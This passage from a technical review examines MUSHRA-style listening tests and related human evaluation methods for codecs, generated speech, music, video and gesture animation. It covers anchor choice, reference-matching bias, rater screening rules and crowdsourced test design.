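The limit of six clips constrains a designer more than any of the other changes, and it has the least evidence behind it. Lechler and colleagues call for research on how long online raters can pay attention. Lechler and Balić later gave five or six as the best number, but they cited this earlier paper, so both papers reflect one team's experience. Yi and colleagues put eight clips on a page, including both low-pass anchors. Of the 49 raters who finished the training, 40 completed all nine items, and all 40 passed the screening. When the same rater scored two identical copies of the reference, the scores typically differed by 4.5 points, though in one case by 50. Raters can evidently handle eight clips, but the test included no shorter pages,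 so we can't tell whether six would have given cleaner scores.

Removing the loop has better support, but it makes it harder for a listener to pin down a brief fault, such as one slurred consonant. Replaying a six-second clip is a reasonable substitute. Lechler and colleagues also argue that, because online platforms have so many raters, a laboratory can test more clips instead of longer ones.

Their raters could each judge at most 12 of the 40 recordings, whereas in ITU's design every listener normally judges every item. Each block of the test held up to 26 clips, enough for four pages of six clips, with one recording per page. A reliable rater could do up to three blocks.

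Crowds on two platforms ranked the codecs in the same order as Cisco's in-house experts. This supports the adapted test as a whole, but Lechler and colleagues did not test the changes one at a time, so the agreement isn't evidence for any particular change.

A page of six clips with one anchor has room for four systems. The laboratory with eight codecs would have to run two tests, and raters in the two tests may use the scale differently. Lechler and colleagues bring such scores together by rescaling them until the reference and the anchor have the same values in every test. If the rescaling follows a straight line, it is

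$$s' = a + (s - a_t)\,\frac{100 - a}{r_t - a_t}$$

where $s$ is a system's score in test $t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the average scores of the anchor and the hidden reference in that test, and $a$ is the anchor's average over all the tests. Suppose the anchor gets 20 and the reference 90 in one test, and the anchor gets 30 and the reference 95 in the other, so that $a$ is 25. A codec with a raw score of 60 ends up at about 68 if it was in the first test and 60 if it was in the second.

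The ITU advises against using additional anchors, such as a codec, to rescale results between tests. The rescaling formula fixes the two ends of the scale, but a mid-quality codec may still score higher beside three poor codecs than beside three excellent ones. Lechler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend choosing carefully which systems to test together. MUSHRA-1S uses the same kind of rescaling but avoids the problem.

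### Choosing the anchor

A low-pass filter only removes high frequencies, while a neural codec is more likely to sound bright and clean but get the voice or a consonant wrong. A rater who hears both on one page has to decide whether a dull but accurate recording is better than a clear but altered one, and people differ on this. The ITU regards weighing one kind of damage against another as the hard part of a MUSHRA test. According to Sporer and Dick, mid-scale scores are sometimes not normally distributed when listeners weigh distortion against lost high frequencies.

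In the test by Yi and colleagues, the 7 kHz anchor should have marked the middle of the range. It scored 60.0, about the same as the neural codecs SNAC (59.9) and WavTokenizer (59.6), and higher than LILAC (51.4) and FocalCodec (48.5). Only DualCodec (74.8) was clearly better. On two of the nine items, more than a quarter of the raters scored this anchor above 90, which ITU treats as a sign that the filter may have barely degraded the item. Three of the items came from LibriSpeech, whose recordings contain nothing above 8 kHz, so cutting them at 7 kHz removes very little.

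The 3.5 kHz anchor came last, at 29.2, although it preserved the words better than some of the codecs. Yi and colleagues ran a speech recogniser on a separate set of nearly 12,000 clips and compared its transcripts with those of the originals. The error rate was 4.85% for the 3.5 kHz anchor, 6.12% for FocalCodec and 9.90% for an earlier version of LILAC. Raters evidently either penalised the muffled sound much more than a few altered words or did not notice the alterations. The anchor's low score therefore reflects how it sounded more than how well it preserved the words.

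Lechler and colleagues ran a pilot with a low-pass anchor. Raters said it made quality harder to judge, because the anchor lacked high frequencies while the systems had coding distortion. The researchers replaced it with Opus at 6 kilobits per second, whose faults come from coding. They report the raters' comments but no scores from the pilot, so the pilot is weak evidence that the switch made the results more accurate. The switch is consistent with ITU's guidance that anchors should have faults similar to those of the systems being tested.

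Low-pass anchors remain common, and they don't necessarily spoil a test. In *Lightweight Neural Prediction for MDCT-Based Perceptual Audio Coding* (2026), 17 trained listeners rated five codec versions at about 110 kilobits per second. The only anchor was a copy low-passed at 3.5 kHz, but the listeners still separated the best version from one only 6 points behind. Trained listeners can probably ignore an anchor that sounds little like the systems being tested more easily than people who have done only one practice page.

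An attachment to the ITU standard says that a new anchor should sound more like the systems than the low-pass copies do, spread the systems' scores over more of the scale, and make mid-quality systems easier to tell apart. If there are two anchors, their scores should be about 20 to 30 points apart. The amount of degradation should vary little between items, a condition the 7 kHz filter did not meet in the test by Yi and colleagues. A new anchor should also keep the ranking of the systems much the same as with the standard anchors.

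To check the condition about order, a laboratory has to run the test twice, once with each set of anchors. The condition also assumes that the low-pass result is correct. If a low-pass anchor had led raters to put two systems in the wrong order, a better anchor that corrected the order would fail.

A codec anchor can also distort the results. Lechler and Balić suspect that the distortion in Opus at 6 kilobits per second caused two codecs to swap places in one of their tests. Nor is this anchor always the worst clip, since it scored better than DRED on noisy speech. Lechler and colleagues asked raters to put the anchor at the bottom in the practice page, and let them continue to further blocks only if they kept doing so. If a system is worse than the anchor, this rule excludes the raters who hear it correctly. A designer therefore needs to pilot the actual items to check that the anchor is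 only slightly worse than the worst system, because Lechler and Balić got the most accurate results when the anchor and the reference closely enclosed the expected range. The test report should describe the anchor in enough detail for another laboratory to make it.

Speech enhancement, which removes noise or echo from a recording, needs a different anchor. Enhancement programs typically leave some noise behind or damage the speech, and a muffled copy of a clean recording has neither fault. By ITU's principle, the untreated noisy recording is a natural candidate, and including it also lets the designer check whether the program improved anything. If a program makes the recording worse, this anchor is no longer the worst version, so a designer might add a second anchor with more noise. The reference is also a problem, because a clean original exists only if the laboratory added the noise itself.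 For recordings with real noise, Lechler and Wojcicki use degradation rating, with the noisy recording as the reference. That suits a codec, which ought to preserve its input, but it would penalise an enhancement program for removing the noise.

In text-to-speech tests, it is hard to choose an anchor of the right quality. In *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), an anchor scored 70.81, higher than every Hindi system in the test.

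### Software

The best-known free program for building these pages is webMUSHRA, from the International Audio Laboratories in Erlangen, Germany. Schoeffler, Bartoschek and colleagues (2018) explain in *webMUSHRA* that browsers could not handle a proper MUSHRA test until web pages could process sound sample by sample, which the short fades require. The designer writes a plain text file that names the reference and the systems' clips for each page. The program shuffles the clips, handles the switching, loops and fades, and sends the scores to a server, which saves them as a table.

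According to the instructions for audiolabs' *webMUSHRA*, two lines in that file make the program generate both low-pass anchors. This convenience may be one reason low-pass anchors persist. A designer who prefers a codec anchor has to prepare the files beforehand and list them with the systems. Leaving out the anchors or the open reference is as easy as generating the low-pass anchors, and Schoeffler and colleagues note that many "MUSHRA-like" tests do so.

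Other free tools have similar functions. *BeaqleJS* runs MUSHRA-style tests and ABX tests, in which a listener decides whether an unknown clip X is the same as A or B. *Web Audio Evaluation Tool* offers many kinds of test and requires no programming. Lechler and colleagues have released code for crowdsourced tests with two functions that webMUSHRA lacks. It checks scores while the rater is still working, so it can discard unreliable ones immediately, and it splits a large test into small parts for different raters.

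None of these programs controls what the rater hears. Schoeffler and colleagues warn that webMUSHRA cannot guarantee correct playback because it does not control the browser, operating system, audio driver or headphones. They advise against relying on it for official evaluations of audio systems.

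## Rating outputs that need not match a reference

Reference-matching bias occurs when raters mark down a good clip because it differs from the open reference. It can arise wherever the human recording is only one of many good outputs, as with music generated from a written prompt and most speech generated from text, especially expressive speech.

### A generator that raters preferred to the recording

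The most direct evidence of this bias comes from *Rethinking MUSHRA*, in which Varadhan and colleagues tested Hindi and Tamil speech generators. They released the results as MANGO, a dataset of 246,000 ratings from 492 raters.

Raters slightly preferred one Tamil generator to the human recordings in direct comparisons (CMOS +0.24), but on MUSHRA pages the generator scored 71 and the recordings 85. Varadhan and colleagues conclude that MUSHRA unfairly penalises systems that can match or exceed human speech, because raters partly score how closely a clip resembles the recording.

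The standard procedure makes this likely. Under ITU's instructions, raters mark down every difference from the reference and give at least one clip 100, so a rater who follows them can at best score a generated clip equal to the recording.

The conclusion depends on the direct comparison being right. A CMOS of +0.24 is small, about the average that would result if one rater in four found the generator slightly better and the others heard no difference. The direct comparison is therefore better evidence that the generator was about as good as the recordings than that it surpassed them. Even so, a system that is about as good should not trail by 14 points.

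Direct comparison and single ratings can also disagree when there is no open reference. In the study by Minixhofer and colleagues, Vevo matched the human recordings on CMOS but trailed them by 0.34 on MOS, where the recordings were rated as ordinary clips. The MOS scale spans four points, so that gap corresponds to eight or nine points out of 100. Reference matching may therefore explain only part of the 14 points in Tamil.

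### Taking the label off the recording

Varadhan and colleagues tried two changes to the MUSHRA page. The first removes the labelled reference. Raters still hear the human recording along with every system's version of the sentence, but none of the clips is labelled. They compare the clips with one another and score each on its merits. The analyst knows which clip is human but treats its score like any other, so a generator can now score higher than the recording. The researchers say this version is fairer to generated speech that surpasses the recording.

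The designer also has to drop the instruction to give at least one clip a score of 100. Otherwise raters will look for the recording, and a rater who recognises it may go back to scoring the other clips by how closely they match it.

Removing the labelled reference could shrink the gap between the recording and the best generator in two ways. It could remove a bias toward the recording, or it could make raters less certain and their scores more erratic, which could pull all the scores together. The gaps between good and poor generators help to distinguish these explanations. If those gaps stay the same while the recording's lead shrinks, the label was probably giving the recording an advantage. If all the gaps shrink in proportion, raters have probably become worse at telling clips apart.

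### Replacing the slider with a scoresheet

The second change addresses what Varadhan and colleagues call judgement ambiguity. With a single slider, raters must decide for themselves how heavily to penalise a mispronounced word compared with a flat melody. The second version gives raters detailed guidelines and a scoresheet on separate aspects of each clip, and a fixed formula turns their answers into the clip's score. Raters' scores varied less with the scoresheet than with the ordinary slider. The researchers also combined the two changes, using the scoresheet on pages with no named reference, and recommend the combination as more reliable and more fine-grained.

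Part of the reduction in spread follows from the arithmetic. Take a simple formula of this type, with $k$ questions that each yield a score $x_i$ from 0 to 100 and a weight $w_i$, where the weights add up to 1:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i x_i$$

If raters' scores on every question have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and their deviations on different questions are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total is

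$$\sigma_s = \sigma \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^2}$$

With four equally weighted questions, $\sigma_s$ is half of $\sigma$. If raters' scores scatter by 20 points on each question, their totals scatter by only 10, although the raters agree no better on any single question.

A narrower spread of scores is useful only if the differences between systems don't shrink by as much. Suppose two generators differ by 20 points on rhythm and not at all on the other three questions. Their totals then differ by 5 points with a standard deviation of 10, so the gap is half the spread. On the rhythm question alone, the gap equals the spread. The scoresheet total would look more reliable but be worse at detecting the difference. A fair comparison of the slider with the scoresheet would therefore use the ratio of gap to spread, or the number of raters each needs to separate the same two systems.

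The formula also replaces the raters' judgement with the researcher's. A rater who thinks a lifeless delivery ruins a bedtime story can't express that in the overall score if the formula gives liveliness a small weight. Some of the disagreement among slider raters reflects real differences in taste, and fixed weights hide those differences. The individual answers are still useful, because a developer can use them to decide whether to work on pronunciation or melody.

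MANGO's raters were trained recruits from agencies, so the results don't show how anonymous online raters would cope with either version. People who do one short session for a few dollars may fill in a long scoresheet carelessly. Training might also have made the recruits better than a crowd at spotting the human recording, with or without a label. The researchers also recomputed scores from smaller sets of raters and utterances, which tests how much a score depends on the choice of raters and utterances. This check can't detect reference matching, because every subset of raters on a standard page heard the same labelled recording.

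### Screening rules and anchors that presuppose the answer

ITU's MUSHRA standard excludes any rater who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items. This is a reasonable attention check in codec tests, since the hidden reference is identical to the open one. In a test of generated speech, the rule can exclude raters as unreliable because of their opinions, for example if they find the actor's reading stilted and score it 80 on too many items.

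The rule also normally raises the recording's average, because it removes raters who gave the recording low scores. Varadhan and colleagues checked how the rule affected scores and ranks. Their Tamil recordings averaged 85, which suggests that the rule could remove many raters. A rater who passes must give the recording at least 90 on at least 85% of the items, so to average 85 overall, that rater would have to average about 57 or lower on the rest.

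*Comprehensive Evaluation of Statistical Speech Waveform Synthesis* (Merritt, Putrycz and colleagues, 2018), an earlier Amazon study, compared three speech generators with human recordings on MUSHRA-style pages. Two groups of 50 Americans took the test at home on headphones, and the researchers did not require them to give any clip 100. The recordings' median score was 84 in one group and 85 in the other, so at least half of their scores fell below 90. Each listener rated 40 pages, so at least 21 of the 50 listeners in each group exceeded ITU's limit on scores below 90. Both groups ranked the recordings and the three generators in the same order, so it would be absurd to exclude two fifths of a panel for careless listening.

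The low-pass anchor has a related problem. In the Hindi part of MANGO, it outscored every generator. The filter removes high frequencies but leaves the actor's words, stress and feeling intact. Codecs all preserve roughly the same performance, so a muffled sound stands out. In the codec test by Yi and colleagues, for example, the more muffled of the two low-pass anchors came last. Generators produce their own performances, so a muffled recording of an actor can easily score higher than clear but lifeless synthetic speech.

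Two explanations fit the Hindi result. The generators may have been worse than muffled human speech, in which case the anchor's score is accurate but the anchor was a poor choice for marking the bottom of the scale. Alternatively, the open reference may have raised the anchor's score, because the anchor matches the reference's pace and melody and no generator does. Hindi and Tamil raters heard different anchors, but comparing the two languages can't show which anchor works better, because any difference could also come from the raters, the generators or the recordings.

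### Doing without the reference or the anchor

ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019) is the BS.2132 standard for tests without a suitable reference. It keeps MUSHRA's page of sliders and its scale, but listeners judge overall quality against their own expectations of how the material should sound. They may then rate single attributes on separate 100-point scales. ITU advises presenting five to nine systems on a page and, where possible, including one or more whose quality is already well understood, for comparison. It asks for about 20 or more experienced listeners, each of whom should rate at least two samples twice. A crowdsourced test can easily copy the layout and the repeated samples, but experienced listeners are harder to recruit.

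Listeners judge less consistently without a reference. Biberger (2024), in *MUSHRA test with open reference; and then without open reference*, a message to a mailing list for hearing researchers, cites a 2020 study by Schepker, Denk, Kollmeier and Doclo. Twenty people rated commercial earphones designed to let outside sound through naturally, first with an explicit reference and then without one. The listeners were more reliable and better at telling the devices apart with the reference. In the same exchange, Hannes Helmholz, a doctoral student at Chalmers University of Technology, reported that listeners who judged 3D sound without a reference gave more varied and inconsistent scores than in earlier MUSHRA tests, although the overall trends were similar.

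Both cases concern equipment that should reproduce a known sound, so the reference made listeners' ratings more consistent by letting them hear the correct output. In a test of generated speech, part of that consistency could come from raters penalising the same legitimate differences from the reference. If ratings become less reliable without the reference, the laboratory can partly compensate by recruiting more raters, but this would not remove a bias that the raters share.

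Without a reference recording, raters can miss wrong words and altered voices, so researchers measure these faults separately. *AudioCALM* (2026), a paper on a model that generates speech, sound effects and music, collects one overall quality score for speech and measures wrong words by word error rate, which compares a speech recogniser's transcript with the intended text. This works for ordinary sentences, but a recogniser can miss a slightly wrong name or a misplaced stress that changes the meaning, so it is sensible to show raters the text beside the sliders as well.

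Another solution is to keep the reference but limit what raters use it for. *Kanade* uses no open reference in its text-to-speech tests. In its voice conversion test, raters hear a recording of the target speaker and judge only whether the clip sounds exactly like the same person. The recording is a suitable reference for the speaker's identity, though not for rhythm or feeling. A laboratory can run tests with and without a reference on the same clips.

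Merritt and colleagues left out the low anchor because they reasoned that no one can define a version of generated speech that is certain to be worse than every other clip on every sentence. In their results, a generator that joins fragments of recorded speech scored lower overall than a newer neural one, about 54.5 points to 58, but higher on text that spells words out, 57.8 to 45.3. A weak generator chosen as the anchor could similarly be good at some kinds of sentence.

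The second group of listeners gave every system an average within 2.2 points of the first group's, so a test with no low anchor can be repeatable. But its lower scores have no fixed meaning. The oldest generator averaged 46.5, and without a standard poor clip the reader can't know whether its speech was mediocre or merely the worst of the four. The two groups' agreement can't show which, because both heard the same four systems.

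A designer can play labelled examples before the test instead of putting an anchor on every page. *AudioCALM* trains its raters with clips that illustrate scores of 1, 3 and 5 on each scale. The examples don't take up space on the page or have to be versions of the same sentence. But raters have to remember them, and the analyst gets no anchor scores for comparing sessions.

Merritt and colleagues also found faults that the ratings did not reveal. Amazon employees listened to all 200 sentences and marked each error by type and severity. The neural generator, which was rated higher, made fewer errors in total than the fragment-joining system (110 against 144) but more critical ones (20 against 12), mostly audio glitches. A company choosing a voice for navigation instructions might care more about the critical errors than about a lead of three or four points in the ratings.

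### Whether to call it MUSHRA

The ITU's complaint about tests that are called MUSHRA but lack a reference or anchors applies to much current work on speech. *Kanade* calls its tests MUSHRA, including those with no open reference. Raul Sanchez-Lopez, a hearing scientist who took part in the exchange with Biberger, argues that a test without a reference is "simply not MUSHRA", because raters must set their own standard before they can rate anything.

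The name matters because readers infer the procedure from it. A score of 70 shows how far the system fell short of the recording if the page included an open recording and a muffled anchor, but without either it may only mean that the system came second out of four. Merritt and colleagues state what they left out and why, so readers can interpret their numbers.

*Ready to Speak* (2026) departs from the standard in the opposite way, by keeping the reference and dropping the anchor. It compares three methods of making a language model write replies that suit being read aloud. The same speech program reads every reply in the same voice, so it is reasonable to drop the standard anchor, a copy with the high frequencies removed, which would not help raters compare the wording. But raters also see one reply presented as the gold-standard answer, with instructions that its hidden copy should score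 near 100. Raters who follow these instructions could hardly show that one of the methods had produced a better reply. The researchers chose the reference text, so their opinion about good wording sets the top of the scale. They could still have included an anchor, such as a reply full of web addresses and abbreviations that is awkward to hear.

### Music from a prompt

Music generated from a prompt such as "a slow piano waltz, melancholy" has no original recording to match, and a speech recogniser cannot check it. The result can also be good music that does not fit the prompt, such as a cheerful guitar tune. In tests of generated music in 2025 and 2026, listeners therefore usually rate quality and fit to the prompt separately. The same problem arises in tests of video generated from text. *AudioCALM* treats a rating for fit to the prompt as essential because no reference exists for music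 and sound effects.

*MusicEval* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the best-documented of these tests, uses expert raters. It collected 2,748 clips that 31 models had made from 384 prompts. Two conservatory teachers and 12 students read each prompt, then rated the clips from 1 to 5 for overall musical impression and separately for how well the music matched the text. Five of them rated every clip. The prompts cover only pop and classical music, where the raters had the most expertise. For six models that were not publicly available, *MusicEval* used clips from the developers' demonstration pages. Developers probably choose their best work for these pages, so those models may look better than they are.

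The researchers also trained a program to predict the experts' scores. For individual clips, the rank correlation between its predictions and the experts' scores was 0.63 for musical impression but 0.44 for fit to the prompt. Either the program was worse at connecting words with music, or the experts judged fit less consistently. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025*, used the same two scores in a competition to predict ratings of generated music.

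If one person gives both scores in succession, they may be lenient about whether a piece fits because they love it. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) reduces this risk by putting the questions on different screens. On one, participants hear two ten-second clips and choose the one they prefer. On the other, they choose the clip that better matches a list of descriptive tags. Each participant answers three questions of each type, and the whole survey has 7,800 of each. Human-made music is compared on the same terms as the other clips, so no clip has to match a reference.

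"Quality" can mean clean sound or good music, and *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) also separates the two. Raters see the prompt, hear two clips of 10 to 30 seconds, and give an overall preference. They then compare the clips on audio quality (professional and free of artefacts), relevance to the text, and musicality. Musicality is still broad, because the instructions define it as pleasing, interesting and creative, and a piece can be pleasing but dull. Raters could also answer that both clips were good or that both were bad, which paired choices normally don't show, but the published results combine these answers as "tie".

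Other tests use fewer rating scales. *CompLex* (2025) recruited raters through social media to score relevance and overall quality from 1 to 100, and received 24 usable responses. *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026) reports its listening results as a single "Overall" MOS from 35 people. It counts 25 of them as experts, but people could qualify by rating their own appreciation of music above 3. A reader can't tell from a single overall score whether a higher-rated entry made better music or followed the prompt more closely.

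Human recordings are an even less reliable standard for music than for speech. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, applied a program trained on human ratings to the output of five music generators and to the human recordings in MusicCaps, a collection of short clips with descriptions. The program gave the generator JASCO 7.80 for production quality and the recordings 6.93. Removing recordings tagged as low quality raised their average only to 6.98. JASCO had an advantage, because it received chords and drum tracks as well as text. The program also predicts preferences between individual clips poorly. Its best score for musicality matched people's choice in 62% of the pairs where they had a preference, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are weak evidence that listeners prefer generated music, but they give a designer good reason not to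 assume that a human recording belongs at the top of the scale.

Liu and colleagues make a milder version of that assumption. They mix real music into each batch and discard the scores of any rater who gives one of these clips less than 3 out of 5. They chose the clips carefully, which makes the check safer, and a threshold of 3 leaves far more room for taste than ITU's 90 out of 100.

Short clips also leave the long-term structure of music almost untested. Among the generators that Zhang and colleagues compared, JASCO produces 10 seconds of music and DiffRhythm produces 95. Cutting every output to 10 seconds makes comparison fair and cheap, but raters can't hear whether a song develops, returns to its chorus or loses coherence.

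## Testing images, video and animated figures

Long clips take even more rater time to test in video than in music, because raters have to watch a whole clip before they can judge it. In *NarrLV* (2025), a benchmark for long generated videos, three annotators judged each pair of videos on three questions. Each annotator needed about three to six minutes per video, so one pair took about 18 to 36 minutes of their combined time.

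### What changes when people watch

The ITU's television standard prescribes viewing conditions, but online raters watch on their own devices. For *GeneVA*, Kang, Silva and colleagues (2025) recruited people through Prolific to mark faults in 16,356 generated videos, and set no display requirements because ordinary viewing has none. This suits obvious faults, such as a hand with six fingers, better than a faint flicker, which a small or dim screen may hide. One challenge described below barred phones and tablets, which is about as much control as crowdsourced video tests usually have.

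How often people watch a clip may also matter. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, seated 40 people in a laboratory and played each five-second clip twice before asking whether it was real. On the first viewing, people mostly looked where a program predicted the picture would draw the eye. On the second, their gaze moved away from those places, which fits the researchers' expectation that viewers would start to search for anomalies. A rater who can replay a clip ten times therefore probably watches it differently from a person scrolling past it once. Kang and colleagues made every video play to the end before raters could mark anything, then let them jump to any frame.

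Video also has no agreed anchor. There is no standard way to make gestures or camera movement worse, as a low-pass filter does for audio. Blurring the picture would produce a poor clip, but generated video is seldom blurry.

Sound also complicates these tests. In the McGurk effect, people hear the same recorded syllable differently depending on how the speaker's lips move, and a similar effect occurs with gestures. Raters may score a moving figure higher because they like its voice. Tests of movement alone therefore have to be silent, but raters need to hear the speech to judge how well the movement suits it.

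### SAMVIQ and HEMVIP

The ITU's video counterpart to MUSHRA was SAMVIQ (Subjective Assessment Methodology for Video Quality), which was designed for video codecs and worked in much the same way, with hidden references and anchors. The ITU withdrew it in early 2020. *HEMVIP* (Jonell, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) adapted MUSHRA's page for videos that have no correct version, in this case the output of gesture generators, which are programs that animate a 3D figure's arms and body as it speaks.

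A HEMVIP page covers one stretch of speech, about ten seconds long, and one question, such as "How human-like are the character's movements?" The rater sees a row of play buttons, one per system, with a slider from 0 to 100 under each and MUSHRA's five labels alongside. Only one video is visible at a time, and clicking another button switches to its video immediately. Eight similar videos are easy to mix up, so each slider has its own colour, which also appears as a border around its video during playback. The software reassigns the colours at random on every page.

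The page has no labelled reference and no anchor, although designers can add an anchor if they have a suitable one. Raters don't have to give any clip 100. Each rater gets a file that fixes the order of the pages and clips, and each system appears at each slider position about equally often across all raters.

Jonell and colleagues hid the attention checks inside the clips. A check looks like any other video until a line of text or a synthetic voice tells the rater to set that video's slider to a certain number. The software accepts answers within three points and allows for numbers that sound alike, such as 13 and 30. Someone who moves the sliders without watching will almost certainly fail.

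To validate its method, the HEMVIP study repeated an earlier paired test. That test had compared a complete gesture generator with six versions of it, each lacking one component, and had compared one of those six with recorded human motion. HEMVIP showed all eight conditions on the same page. The study recruited 184 raters from Prolific, 46 for each of four questions, and collected 14,168 ratings, nearly the same number as the earlier test.

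The earlier study made seven comparisons on each of four questions, giving 28 contrasts. When the researchers counted only which of two clips a rater had scored higher, the two studies agreed on whether the difference was significant in 23 contrasts, and the other five differences were in the same direction. When they also used the size of the difference between the sliders, one standard statistical test agreed with the earlier study in 27 contrasts and another in 26. The slider positions evidently contained information that a simple choice between clips would have lost.

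HEMVIP was also faster than paired comparison. Raters spent an average of 176 seconds on each page of eight videos. In a related paired test, raters spent about 32 seconds on each pair, so judging all 28 pairs of eight systems would take an estimated 896 seconds. This estimate assumes that each rater sees every pair for every item, which Girard and colleagues avoided in their customer-service experiment by spreading the pairs over different replies. HEMVIP's advantage is small for a developer who only wants to compare a new system with seven others, because those seven pairs would take 224 seconds. Most HEMVIP raters mentioned how repetitive it was to watch eight videos with the same sound.

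The agreement with the earlier test is good evidence that sliders and paired choices lead to the same conclusions, but weaker evidence that those conclusions are right. Three of the four questions were about how well the movements matched the speech, yet the clips also differed in how natural the movements looked. If smooth movement makes any gesture seem to fit the speech, it would have affected the results of both tests.

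### The GENEA challenges

GENEA (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) is a series of challenges in which teams train gesture generators on the same recordings. The organisers render every team's output on the same 3D figure and test it with crowdsourced raters, so differences in the scores come from the generators and not from the animation.

*A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 2020 challenge, which used HEMVIP's sliders in two studies of 125 raters each. In one, raters watched silent videos and judged only how human-like the movement was. In the other, the videos had sound, and raters were told to judge how appropriate the gestures were for the speech and to disregard the quality of the motion. As a control, the second study also included real human motion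 taken from a different stretch of speech.

This mismatched motion should have scored low, but its median of 56 was higher than that of any generator, the best of which got 50. Human motion with its own speech got 81. A later analysis found a correlation of 0.51 between how human-like a piece of motion looked and how well raters thought it suited the speech. Raters had been told to ignore the quality of the motion, but it still influenced their scores.

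For the 2022 challenge, Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge*, kept the slider ratings of silent videos for human-likeness but replaced the other test. Raters saw two videos with the same speech and motion from the same system, but the motion belonged to that speech in only one of them. They chose the better match or called it a tie. A system whose gestures are unrelated to the speech will score about 50%, regardless of the quality of its motion.

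Human motion scored 74% in the full-body part of the challenge and 75% in the upper-body part, while the best generators reached about 60% in each. But on human-likeness, one team's entry beat the human recordings in both parts, with a median of 71 against 70 for full body and 69 against 63 for upper body. The organisers warned against calling the entry superhuman. Motion capture records fingers poorly, the figure had no face, and the winning team built its gestures from hand-picked, high-quality recordings. A standard MUSHRA page could not have produced this result, because it fixes the recording's score at 100.

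The new test of fit was less biased but coarser. The correlation between human-likeness and raters' choices fell to 0.26 for full bodies and 0.32 for upper bodies. With a similar number of responses per system, the full-body sliders separated 40 of the 45 pairs of systems on human-likeness, while the choices separated only 13 on fit. Part of that gap may reflect real similarity in fit, since most generators were about equally bad at matching the speech. Raters also tend to give ties to a system that hardly moves, because they see little difference between the options.

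Comparing each system only with itself also makes its score independent of the other systems in the test, so researchers who use the same recordings can compare results across studies.

### Nagy and colleagues: from sliders to choices

Few researchers outside the challenges took up these methods. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, surveyed 26 papers on gesture generators published from 2023 to 2025 at leading conferences on graphics and computer vision. None used mismatched clips or any other method to keep motion quality from influencing judgments of fit. Some papers showed stick figures, and others showed bodies without skin or clothing. Researchers asked raters about natural, smooth, realistic or human-like motion, with no shared definitions of these terms. Depending on the study, raters gave scores, made choices or ranked several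 videos.

Researchers had directly compared only 19 of the 325 possible pairs among the 26 systems. Ten of those comparisons were against weak baselines released with a dataset, so nobody could tell from the literature which generator was best.

Nagy and colleagues therefore designed a common test for BEAT2, a widely used collection of recorded speech and gestures. They replaced the sliders with a choice between two videos. They reasoned that choosing takes less mental effort than scoring several videos and that raters agree more when they choose, which matters for a subject as difficult as gestures. They convert the choices into ratings using a system borrowed from chess, in which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of comparisons. Researchers can add a new system to the ranking without comparing it with every older one.

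In the test of realism, raters watch two silent videos and answer the question "In which video does the character gesture more like a real person?" They choose one of five options, from "left clearly better" to "right clearly better", and then tick their reasons. The clips last 7 to 12 seconds because shorter ones often contained no gestures and raters would have found it hard to concentrate on longer ones. The researchers covered the figure's face with a white mask. They also cropped the picture at the knees, because sliding feet would have distracted raters from the hands. The test therefore doesn't assess foot movement.

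The test of how well the motion fits the speech goes a step further than the one in the 2022 challenge. Both videos now show the same motion and differ only in sound. One has the speech that the motion was made for, and the other has a different passage in the same speaker's voice. Each passage is used equally often as the matching speech and as the mismatched speech. Since the picture is identical, its quality can't sway the choice.

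The developers of six published generators prepared their own systems for the test and submitted five versions of each clip to prevent cherry-picking. More than 600 raters on Prolific cast over 16,000 votes. On realism, the human recordings ranked first with 1,133 points, and four generators scored between 1,070 and 1,102. By the rating formula, those four would win 41% to 46% of comparisons with the recordings. AMUSE (824) and DiffuseStyleGesture (701) were far behind, although both had come close to human motion in their originally reported results.

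The systems ranked very differently on fit to the speech. Human recordings scored 74%. DiffuseStyleGesture, last on realism, tied with HoloGest for the best score among the generators, at about 60%. ConvoFusion, the best generator on realism, scored at chance, as did RAG-Gesture, which was designed to match gestures to the meaning of the speech. Five of the six systems had earlier been reported to fit the speech at near or above the human level. Some of the difference may come from retraining several of the systems on new data, but a flawed question in the earlier tests more likely explains most of it, since smooth motion alone could have earned those scores.

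Nagy and colleagues concluded that fitting gestures to speech was far from solved, but that conclusion became outdated when they added a seventh system. The new model came from the developers of the Seamless Interaction dataset, and its addition brought the total to 20,000 votes. According to the supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, Seamless scored 1,112 on realism against 1,118 for the human recordings, and 75.1% on fit against 73.9%. Both differences are well within the margins of error.

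A tie with the human recordings on this test is a weaker result than it sounds. When raters in the original study gave reasons, they ticked rhythm and timing much more often than meaning or emotion, so a generator could probably reach the human score with well-timed hand movements and few gestures that illustrate the speech. Gestures that would suit any sentence equally well score 50%, even if no viewer would object to them. The recordings also have faults, so matching them is a modest standard.

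### Images and video from a prompt

Image tests are simpler because a still picture has no sound or duration, and a rater can compare two side by side. The main difficulty has been sloppy procedure. In 2023, Otani and colleagues proposed a protocol for text-to-image tests that other researchers could verify, with standard instructions and quality control.

A year later, a team led by Zhang (not the team that compared music generators) introduced T2VHE, a protocol for testing video generators. As Shi and colleagues recount, Zhang's team first surveyed how researchers ran such tests and found little consistency. Some collected one overall preference, and others split quality into more than ten aspects. Researchers usually recruited the raters themselves, and many didn't report how many there were or how they were trained. The number of prompts varied by orders of magnitude. T2VHE prescribes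 defined criteria, training for raters, paired choices, and a statistical model in place of raw win rates, which mislead when some systems face weaker opponents. It also skips comparisons that are no longer worth collecting as the test proceeds, which cuts the cost by roughly half.

Paired choices are common in studies from 2025 and 2026, usually with a separate choice for each criterion, but some studies still use five-point ratings. In *LoCoT2V-Bench* (2025), three annotators scored a sample of long videos from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores into a MOS.

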